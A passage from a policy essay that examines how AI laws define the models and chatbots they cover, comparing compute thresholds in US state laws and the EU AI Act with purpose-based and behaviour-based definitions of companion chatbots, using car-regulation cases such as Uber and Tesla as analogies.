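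The EU AI Act leaves a bigger gap because its duties fall on providers, which it defines as those that put a model on the market. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a company's use of an unreleased model to write the code for its public chatbot counts as essential.

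### What goes into the total

Two developers could report very different computing totals for the same model, depending on which operations they include. Under the state laws, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Fine-tuning is extra training on selected data, and in reinforcement learning the model tries tasks and learns from a score. The Commission's guidelines give more detail on what to count.

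| Operations spent on | State laws | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run, called pre-training | Included | Included |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating private training text with another model | Not mentioned | Included, even for text the developer throws away |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Not mentioned | Included |
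| Training the larger model that a smaller one learns from | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Answering users after release | Outside "training" | Outside "training" |

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. Fine-tuning then usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and the largest share they knew of for a language model was about 14 percent, so measuring every small update seemed to add a lot of work for little benefit. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported with policy writers from Google DeepMind in 2025 that developers had been increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months. Reasoning training uses methods such as reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem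 in steps. Pre-training compute was growing only four- or fivefold a year, and they estimated that reasoning training could soon use more. The states' broader count has therefore held up better than a count of pre-training alone.

The Commission lets a provider estimate its compute by any method, as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. This is reasonable because the provider has to make the estimate before training begins. But a provider that expects to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations could report 9.5 × 10^24 and stay within the margin. Deliberately choosing the low figure would break the rule, because the provider must use its best judgement and document its assumptions, but an outsider would struggle to prove intent.

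### When a second company continues the training

A company can also start from a model that somebody else trained. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its parameters, and an unrelated company then adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it seems to be a frontier model, but neither company passed the threshold itself. On a literal reading, neither is a frontier developer.

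A regulator might reject that reading. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. Under the Illinois text, coverage doesn't depend on how much computing power "the person" used, so the second company would have a weaker argument there.

Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if its changes are significant. The Commission generally presumes this when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Outsiders often don't know the original figure, so they can instead use a third of the legal threshold, which is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for other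 general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). In the example, the second company adds only 22 percent and so would normally avoid provider duties, but the first company is already far above the EU threshold.

### A large model and the small one it trains

Suppose a developer builds a model with 500 billion parameters and pre-trains it on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The Commission's guidelines give a rough formula for such models, six operations for each parameter and each token:

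6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

The developer then spends about 23 days, or two million seconds, on reinforcement learning. It uses 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them half busy on average:

50,000 × 2,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^25 operations

The total is 1.1 × 10^26, just above the states' threshold and eleven times the EU's. If the states counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler advised, the model would be well below their threshold.

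The developer then trains a smaller model on text that the large model generates, or trains it to imitate the large model's predictions. Both methods are called distillation. The small model here has 50 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which the large model generated 1 trillion.

| Work on the small model | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 | 3 × 10^24 |
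| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^24 |
| Writing 1 trillion tokens with the large model, at about two operations per parameter | 1 × 10^24 |
| Total | 6 × 10^24 |

The small model's training compute is about a seventeenth of the states' threshold and 60 percent of the EU's. None of the laws counts the 1.1 × 10^26 operations used to train the large model toward the small model's total, although much of the small model's ability may come from the large one.

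If the developer had the large model write 10 trillion tokens and kept only the best tenth, the EU's rule on discarded text would require it to count all of them. Writing them would take 10^25 operations, raising the total to 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. The state laws don't mention this work, and even if a court included it, the small model would remain far below 10^26.

If the developer releases only the small model, it is still a frontier developer in California because it trained the large one. If its revenue is high enough, it has to manage the risks of using the large model internally. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the small model, which is the one the public uses. In the EU, the large model may never come under the Act. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* (Harned, 2024) describes this route. The Commission can respond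 by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. Its guidelines also treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, and name distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. The developer would reply that the small model had its own pre-training run.

To close this route, the original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. But a frontier model also had to cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the large model in the example cost about $77 million and the small one about $4 million, so the original Act would not have covered either. Dollar thresholds also weaken as chips get cheaper, because the same money buys more operations.

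### What carmakers did

Carmakers have faced numerical thresholds for decades. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) measures how they responded to the American gas guzzler tax, which manufacturers pay on new passenger cars rated below 22.5 miles per gallon. The tax rises in steps, from $1,000 for a car just below that figure to $7,700 for one below 12.5. Raising a car's rating from 22.4 to 22.5 can therefore save the maker $1,000 on every one it sells.

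If manufacturers had ignored the steps, the ratings would have spread fairly smoothly across them. Sallee and Slemrod found too many cars just on the favourable side of the cut-offs and too few just on the other side. Manufacturers were adjusting their cars slightly to qualify for a lower tax, which often improved fuel economy by only a fraction of a mile per gallon.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found a more harmful response in Japan, where a car's fuel-economy target depends on its weight. The target drops in steps as weight rises, so a manufacturer can earn an easier target by making a car slightly heavier. Ito and Sallee compared the distribution of car weights with the smooth one they would have expected without the steps. Cars clustered just above the weight cut-offs, and the clusters moved when the government moved the cut-offs. Ito and Sallee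 estimated that manufacturers had made about 10 percent of Japanese cars heavier in response, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which partly defeated the purpose of the standard, and they do more damage in a crash.

Compute resembles weight in the Japanese standard more than fuel economy in the American tax, because it is only correlated with the dangerous capabilities that legislators care about. A developer that shifts its effort into methods the law doesn't count may produce an equally dangerous model that regulators are less likely to notice.

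The car studies also point to a weakness in the argument that a developer must give up capability to get under the threshold. A large cut in compute would reduce capability, but a developer near the line needs only a small cut. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could drop below 10^26 by cutting 5 percent. Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that a cut this small would sacrifice little capability. OpenAI probably made o1 by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o, using less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that performance would have barely changed if OpenAI had spent that extra compute on more pre-training instead.

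So far there is no AI equivalent of the car studies. Economists could see published ratings for thousands of cars, whereas only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations and many developers don't publish their compute. A cluster of models just below the threshold would be hard to detect. It would be even harder to interpret, since a company may have chosen that amount of compute for other reasons.

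### More capability from the same count

Developers have several ways to make a model more capable without raising its official compute total, and they use most of them for ordinary commercial reasons. Training methods also keep getting more efficient. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that supports such thresholds, cites research suggesting that these improvements have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU threshold.

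Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress rather than circumvention. That is a fair description of motive, but a model that becomes legal to build without safeguards is just as risky whether or not anyone meant to evade the threshold. They also point out that the right correction isn't obvious, because better methods are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper chips and evidence that existing models are fairly safe are reasons to raise it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update its figure and that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

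Reasoning training has a similar effect because it yields more capability per operation than pre-training. GPT-4o correctly answered 48 percent of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and o1 at its highest setting correctly answered 77 percent. On hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. The laws count this training but weight each operation the same as in pre-training, so the total barely rises.

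Part of o1's gain came from working through more steps before it responds, which uses more compute per answer. No threshold described here counts that compute because it is used after training. Tools can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which makes a Claude model a much better coder by giving it access to outside tools and databases. Harned describes researchers who combined six openly available models, each below 10^26 operations, by passing each one's output to others. The combination beat GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow instructions.

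Distillation is the most useful way for a company to stay below the threshold, because it can sell the resulting model as a product. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. It was a small language model from before the current generation, so the figures may not carry over to frontier models. But Epoch AI reports that distillation is becoming standard practice at the leading companies, mainly because smaller models are cheaper and faster to run. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly from a larger one, Behemoth. A company can therefore end up with popular products below the threshold just by following ordinary practice.

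Merging is easier for regulators to handle. A developer can combine the parameters of two models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, into one that may outperform both. The EU guidelines count the compute used for both, a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. In the American states, a regulator would have to argue that merging is a "material modification" and that the compute used to train both models counts.

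### Revenue and users

The states' revenue threshold is harder to evade by restructuring because it counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer or share an owner with it. A company can't avoid the threshold by moving its research into a small subsidiary. But a large investor that doesn't control the developer is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count.

Revenue is a sensible measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but it has little to do with how dangerous the company's model is. A new laboratory could raise billions of dollars, train a model with 10^27 operations and earn almost nothing from it. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it wouldn't need a published safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit. The original RAISE Act would have treated this laboratory as a large developer because its threshold was $100 million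 spent on training compute. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a user threshold, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. Heim and Koessler suggest combining user numbers with compute to catch the most widely used models. But nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release, so a user threshold can't trigger safeguards during training.

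For companion systems, compute is the wrong measure. Heim and Koessler say the law should usually look at the type of use when the risk depends on how people use a system. The study helper from the first section could run on the small distilled model and still become a lonely teenager's closest confidant. It could also run on another company's frontier model, but that company's duties under the state laws concern catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

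A user threshold would fit companion systems better, because more users generally means more people at risk. It would still miss a small app whose few thousand users depend on it heavily. A company could offer the same chatbot under several names, each below the threshold, unless the law added up the users of all its products and affiliates. It could also argue that some people, such as those who chat without an account, don't count as users.

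### Where the defence holds

Compute thresholds are most reliable at the very top of the range. A company that wants the most capable model will generally use as much compute as it can afford and put any efficiency gains into making the model better. If it stayed below 10^26 operations while its rivals used several times as much, it would have to give up the lead. Epoch AI, despite its criticisms of compute thresholds, expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where companies use the most compute.

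Developers behind the frontier give up much less by staying below the threshold. A company content to be a year behind the leaders can use better methods, distillation and extra compute at answering time to offer a capable model under the line. Its incentive to do so depends on the duties and penalties it would avoid. California mostly requires developers to publish plans and reports, and the state caps penalties at $1 million per violation. According to SB 53, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so most of them would gain little from redesigning a model to avoid the law. The EU requires more, including model evaluations and cybersecurity measures, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's threshold is also lower, in the range where more companies can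 afford to train a model and where distillation from a larger one is easiest.

Outside verification works best when a developer rents its chips, because the cloud provider has its own records. When a company owns its data centres, there are no such records to check. Transformer argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, since it would stand a good chance of getting caught. That is a fair response to the fear of secret training runs, but it doesn't address a developer that reports its compute honestly and has arranged the work so that most of it doesn't count towards the threshold.

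## Definitions based on the maker's purpose

Because training compute indicates little about companion systems, many legislators define them by what the maker built them for. Under such a definition, a chatbot counts as a companion if its maker designed or sells it as one, but the same software sold for booking flights does not.

Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, call these definitions "intent-based". In their survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, they found them in the GUARD Act, a federal bill, and in bills before five state legislatures. Other laws define companion chatbots by what the software can do (California's SB 243) or by how it behaves (New York's law).

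### Why purpose is an attractive test

American law already defines drugs partly by their intended use. Peppermint oil sold as a fragrance is a cosmetic, but the same oil sold as a cure for migraines is a drug.

It also seems fair to judge a company by its own choices. A maker decides what product to design and how to advertise it, but can't control what every customer does with it. If a user starts confiding in a spreadsheet program's help assistant, the company hasn't become a seller of AI companions.

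Under a definition based on purpose, a company can tell whether a law applies before it has any customers, but it may not learn how its chatbot behaves with a distressed fourteen-year-old until one uses it. A company that sets out to build an AI girlfriend knows from the start that a companion law applies, so it can plan the age checks. Makers of airline assistants and coding tools know just as early that the law doesn't apply to them, even if their products run on the same language model.

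Some companies would also find it expensive to hide their purpose. Replika's maker advertises it as "the AI friend to fall in love with", and Nomi's maker promises "a soul", as McStay notes in *Intimate Functionality* (2026). Their customers want a companion, so these companies would lose much of their business if they stopped offering one. The trigger is much weaker against a company whose customers came for something else and began confiding in the chatbot later.

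### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would bar anyone under 18 from using an "AI companion". The original text covered a chatbot that gives human-like responses and "is designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated personal or emotional exchanges, such as those with a friend, companion or therapist. Gluck and Fryc paraphrase the approach as "designed or marketed", but the bill's definition didn't mention marketing.

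A purpose test can be broad. The digital-rights group EFF argued that this definition would easily cover general-purpose tools like ChatGPT. A patient, friendly assistant arguably "facilitates" emotional interaction whenever a user wants it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee then replaced the definition in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026). The version it reported in May drops the word "designed" and classifies a chatbot by what it does. It covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction by showing persistent affection or engaging with the user's "emotional disclosures". It also covers one that does so by keeping up a persona and holding itself out as "a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity". The study helper would probably qualify because it asks a girl about her parents' separation, whatever its maker intended.

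Both versions exempt chatbots that give only limited replies and cannot respond outside "a narrow specified purpose". The company specifies that purpose, but the software must actually be unable to go beyond it.

The committee's amendments also gave companies more to gain from reclassifying their products. The original bill required every chatbot company to verify its users' ages, while the amended one requires this only for companions, so a company outside the definition now avoids both the ban on minors and the cost of age checks. The maximum civil penalty rose from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation.

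The committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote at the end of June, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). The House companion bill, published by the U.S. Congress, keeps the "is designed to" wording. If each chamber passed its own version, negotiators would have to choose whether the definition depends on the maker's purpose or the chatbot's behaviour.

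### The British plan

On June 15, 2026, the British government announced a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) describes them as "designed to simulate sexual relationships or roleplay with users". The department's accompanying progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), is narrower and applies the ban to services "whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships to their users". Children would keep access to general-purpose chatbots, which the government values for learning and finding information.

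The plan isn't law yet. In July the government published its full response, also called *Growing up in the online world* (2026), which leaves the detailed definitions to later regulations. The government promised regulations on social media by the end of 2026 and the rest within a year of the response. Keir Starmer's government has since ended, but the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, kept the timetable for social media and still listed protections against chatbots.

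### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses purpose to decide which systems are high-risk, the class with the heaviest duties short of a ban. With some exceptions, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in an annex, such as evaluating students' learning or screening job applicants. The Act defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", and regulators look for it in the instructions, the technical documentation, and the provider's sales materials and statements.

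The provider writes all of these documents, but both the manual and the sales materials count. A company can't safely write "not for grading" in the instructions while its sales staff tell schools that the product grades essays.

But a maker that describes its system's purpose consistently can use a disclaimer to shift the duties to someone else. Under the Act, a business that changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system already on the market to a listed use becomes its provider. A school that adopts a general-purpose chatbot as its official essay marker could therefore take on duties that the chatbot's maker is far better able to perform.

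The annex doesn't list companionship, so the study helper might be high-risk for evaluating homework but not for becoming a girl's closest confidant.

The Act's definition of intended purpose is in force. The high-risk duties that depend on it were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, the duties for the uses in the annex would start no later than December 2027.

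### How a regulator proves what a company meant

A company first states its product's purpose in the terms of service, app store listing and instructions, which takes little effort. The study helper's maker writes that the product "supports learning and is not intended for companionship". A regulator who disagrees then has to find evidence that the company intended a different use.

American copyright law offers an example. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered two companies that gave away file-sharing software, which people used mostly to copy music and films illegally. The court found strong evidence that the companies wanted this. Internal documents showed that both had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service that had closed after losing a similar case. Neither had tried to build a filter to block the illegal copying, and both earned more from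 advertising as people used the software more. But the court said that knowing about the illegal copying would not have been enough to make the companies liable, and neither would the missing filter or the business model without other evidence of intent.

A regulator could look for the same kinds of evidence about the study helper:

- **Advertising** is public and easy to collect, but the company can rewrite it in an afternoon.
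- **Internal documents** might include a plan to increase "emotional stickiness". They are often the most convincing evidence, but the regulator needs legal power to obtain them, and a well-advised company stops writing them.
- **Product settings** show what the company chose to build. If the chatbot sends a message at ten at night asking how a girl is feeling, somebody decided that it should. But the company can offer an innocent explanation for most settings, such as that a tutor also needs to remember its pupils.
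- **Known use** appears in the company's own records. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported that children and adults both turn to chatbots for companionship, so the maker of a popular chatbot can hardly claim to be surprised. It can still say that it never wanted this.

Once a company's lawyers have removed evidence of purpose from its advertising and internal documents, the regulator has only the product's settings and known use, which *Grokster* treated as the weakest evidence. *Grokster* concerned copyright, and a legislature could direct courts to infer an AI companion's purpose from its settings alone, though that would bring the test close to one based on behaviour.

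Access to internal documents also depends on how the law is written. The original GUARD Act gave the Attorney General express power to issue subpoenas in investigations. The committee removed that provision along with the purpose wording. The Attorney General could still seek documents after filing a lawsuit, but would have less evidence when deciding whether to file.

### Primary purpose, a purpose and foreseeable use

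Suppose 90 percent of students' messages to the study helper are about homework and 10 percent are about their private lives. Its maker designed the late-night messages to keep students talking. Whether a purpose definition covers the study helper then depends on how important that purpose must be under the law.

| Test | Replika | The study helper | A general-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
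| Companionship is the **primary purpose** | Covered | Not covered, because most use is homework | Not covered |
| Companionship is **a purpose** | Covered | Covered, if the regulator can prove why the maker added the late-night messages | Depends on its features and advertising |
| Companionship is a **reasonably foreseeable use** | Covered | Covered | Covered |

"Primary purpose" is the easiest test to escape because a company can add other purposes. A companion app might add language lessons, recipes and a homework mode until companionship is one feature of twelve. Its users may still spend nearly all their time talking to its AI companions, so the result depends on whether a regulator counts features, minutes or revenue. The test also depends on a chatbot having a main purpose. A supporter of the GUARD Act, quoted by Representative Blake Moore's office (2026), said that one chatbot can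 be a tutor, confidant, therapist and companion "simultaneously".

If a definition requires only that the regulated use be "a purpose" of the system, a maker can't avoid it by adding other features, but the regulator still has to prove intent. The GUARD Act's original "is designed to" wording works roughly this way, since it doesn't require companionship to be the main aim.

A "reasonably foreseeable use" test removes the need to prove what anybody wanted, because it depends on what a sensible maker would have expected. But it loses the advantages of a purpose test. Any maker of a friendly assistant can foresee that some users will confide in it, so the law would cover nearly all such assistants. The EU AI Act avoids this by using foreseeability only after a system counts as high-risk. The provider must then plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as for the intended purpose.

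Foreseeability matters even more for frontier models. No company trains one to help someone make a biological weapon, so a definition based on a dangerous purpose would miss the dangers that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

### "Similar intimate functionalities"

The British government recognised part of the problem. Its progress statement cites evidence of grooming-like behaviour on general-purpose chatbots as well as on dedicated companion apps. The June announcement therefore added a rule that would also bar under-18s from "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots, however they are labelled. Under this rule, a general-purpose assistant could stay open to children while some of its features were locked.

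The scope of the restriction depends on its wording. One chapter of the progress statement restricts features "that enable sexually explicit interaction", while the foreword restricts features "specifically designed to enable" it. The first wording might cover an ordinary assistant that drifts into sexual role-play after an hour of conversation. Under the second, the company could reply that it never designed a feature for this.

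McStay, a professor at Bangor University who studies machines that imitate empathy, points out that nobody has defined "intimate functionality". If the regulations cover only sexual role-play, they will miss assistants that teenagers treat as confidants, and the teenage users he surveyed mostly named ChatGPT. If they cover emotional support, Parliament will have to define empathic design, and a well-funded developer can easily argue that its product falls outside the definition.

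He would rather regulate "emulated empathy", technology engineered to look as though it cares. He recommends an IEEE technical standard on the subject, whose working group he chaired. His diagnosis is persuasive, but a company could still argue that its assistant is not "engineered to" seem caring and is merely polite. The standard's practical advice avoids that argument, since a regulator can check whether a chatbot repeats during long sessions that it has no feelings.

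The government's July response also relies less on purpose. It would require chatbots to impose regular breaks on all users under 18, but would exempt chatbots "typically used in business or customer service settings". A regulator could require the breaks without proving that a chatbot was meant to be a companion.

### Uber's "self-driving" cars that were not autonomous

Carmakers and technology companies have already disputed whether a maker's description of a machine determines its legal classification. California requires a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. The statute defines these vehicles by capability, covering technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", but companies have responded by describing how they intend people to use the car.

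On December 14, 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvos that could steer, brake and accelerate themselves. It had announced them to the city as self-driving Ubers but hadn't applied for a permit. The permit cost $150 and required the holder to report crashes and each time a person had to take over from the software.

Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, argued that the cars weren't autonomous in the legal sense because they couldn't drive without monitoring and an employee sat behind the wheel ready to take over. In his view they were no different from a Tesla on Autopilot, which needed no permit.

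California's rules then required a trained person in the driver's seat of every autonomous test car. Under the argument that this person's presence made a car non-autonomous, no lawful test would have needed a permit.

On the day of the launch, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Uber to stop. Uber refused. On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. In March 2017 Uber obtained the California permit it had said it didn't need. The DMV never had to prove in court that Uber needed the permit, because a car can't legally use the road without registration. Regulators have no comparable way to shut down a chatbot within a week.

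### Tesla's "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla used much the same argument with more success. It sold customers a feature called Full Self-Driving while telling the DMV that the feature was driver assistance, because the driver had to watch the road and stay ready to take over. The DMV accepted this, so customers could use the feature on public streets without Tesla having to treat their cars as autonomous test vehicles. In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla it was reconsidering, but it eventually acted against Tesla's advertising instead.

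Tesla had claimed on its website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about both names for years.

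The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, putting the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV confirmed that it would not suspend either licence (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

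The DMV therefore made Tesla correct the advertising that conflicted with its cars' legal description, but Tesla could keep the cars in the same legal category. The DMV's decision even supported that category, since it stated that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles.

Making the company change its advertising was reasonable for a car that really did need a driver. It would be the wrong remedy for an app that its maker advertises as a friend but describes in its terms of service as a "wellness tool". If the chatbot does behave like a friend, the advertisement is accurate and the terms of service are misleading. A regulator that only made the company drop the word "friend" would help it avoid the companion law.

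Tesla is still fighting the finding. In a complaint dated February 13, 2026, it asked a Los Angeles court to set aside the DMV's order, saying the order "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026).

Buyers have had trouble using the same advertising in court. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a group because they hadn't shown that they had all seen the same allegedly false statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider. Companion apps could raise the same problem, since a company can show each user a different advertisement.

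## Definitions based on what the system does or can do

A definition based on behaviour classifies software by how it acts towards its users, whatever its maker calls it. A law with such a definition covers a chatbot that remembers a user's personal problems and asks about them in a later conversation, even if its terms of service describe it as a wellness tool.

The best argument for this approach is that harm comes from what a system does. A teenager who stops seeing her friends because a chatbot is easier to talk to is responding to its memory, warmth and late-night messages, which would be the same whatever the company called it. A regulator can also collect evidence of this behaviour without the company's help, by opening an account, talking to the chatbot for a few weeks and saving the conversations. By contrast, proving the chatbot's intended purpose usually takes internal documents.

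A behavioural definition also takes account of changes to a product after launch. Suppose the study helper had launched without memory and gained it in an update a year later. The update itself would bring the app within a behavioural definition, but under a purpose test a regulator would also have to show that the company's aims had changed. Two laws from 2026 attach duties to such updates. China requires a provider to carry out a security assessment when it adds functions for emotional companionship to a service. California's Adam's Law, whose text GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires a risk assessment before a company releases a new companion chatbot or an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance".

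### How the companion laws describe behaviour

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The definitions in these laws range from a single broad capability to a list of specific behaviors.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, takes the capability route. It covers an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Three kinds of bot fall outside it:

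- bots "used only for" customer service, technical assistance and certain business tasks
- video-game characters that keep to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses

The duties are fairly light. A company must have a protocol for users who mention suicide, and must tell people that the chatbot is artificial if they might reasonably think otherwise. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

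New York's 2025 law defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing three things (New York State Senate, *Section 1700 Definitions*, 2025). It retains information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged, asks unprompted emotional questions, and keeps up a dialogue about the user's personal life. A chatbot must do all three to count as a companion, because the definition joins them with "and".

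Gluck and Fryc class this as a behavioural definition, but it depends on purpose in two places. The words "designed to" let a company argue about intent, although the list at least shows a court what to look for. The law also exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. The study helper does all three things on the list, but its maker could say it sells research assistance.

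Several states use much broader wording. Tobey and colleagues group Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as states whose laws cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". A company can hardly avoid this definition by redesigning its chatbot, because software that doesn't simulate conversation isn't a chatbot. The first version of Colorado's bill, *HB26-1263* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), applied to publicly accessible AI that "primarily simulates human conversation". Gluck and Fryc had warned that such wording may cover old customer-service tools that follow a script. The final act, summarised in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), adds that the communications must be "adaptive", which should exclude fixed scripts. The word "primarily" still leaves a loophole for an app that puts its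 chat window beside flashcards, worksheets and a calendar.

Lawyers disagree about which group Connecticut belongs to. The National Law Review describes Connecticut's definition as covering AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship. That description is close to California's wording and narrower than Colorado's.

Connecticut also uses capability to decide whether children may use a product. Under the act, which became law in May 2026, companies must keep minors away from any AI companion that is "capable of" certain harmful conduct, if that danger was "reasonably foreseeable". According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, this conduct includes encouraging self-harm, violence, disordered eating and unlawful drinking or drug use. Tobey and colleagues add that it includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

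California's legislature passed a similar ban, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of such conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because a ban that broad might in effect have kept children from using chatbots at all, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). His concern was reasonable, because almost any general-purpose model can produce a sentence that encourages self-harm, given enough time and the right prompts. A test based only on what a model is "capable of" would therefore exclude children from all of them, so the outcome in Connecticut depends on what a company should have foreseen. That wording could penalise careful companies, because a company that tests its chatbot thoroughly will have records of rare failures, while one that tests little can say it found none. A court can respond that a reasonable company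 would have tested.

New York went further with a law for minors, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", which includes ChatGPT and nearly every other modern chatbot. From January 1, 2027, companies may not give minors any of twelve "unsafe" features. These include suggesting that the chatbot is human or feels emotions, flattering the user, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and bringing up personal matters from an earlier session. One such feature "at any point" in the interaction is enough for a violation.

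China's measures took effect on July 15, 2026. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to "continuous emotional interaction services", including emotional care, companionship and support, that use AI to simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating. The December 2025 draft covered essentially any AI service that combined human-like features with emotional interaction. The final text added the word "continuous" and listed services that the measures don't cover, including customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research.

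This narrowing removed many ordinary products without letting companies easily avoid the measures by relabeling their products, because the listed services are exempt only if they "do not involve continuous emotional interaction". The study helper is an educational service, but it would still be covered if it asked a girl about her parents every evening. Coverage matters because the measures forbid providers to offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and children under fourteen need a parent's consent for any other service of this kind. The translated text doesn't define "continuous", which could mean a three-hour conversation or five minutes a day for a year.

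| Law | Wording | Who it covers | Who it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
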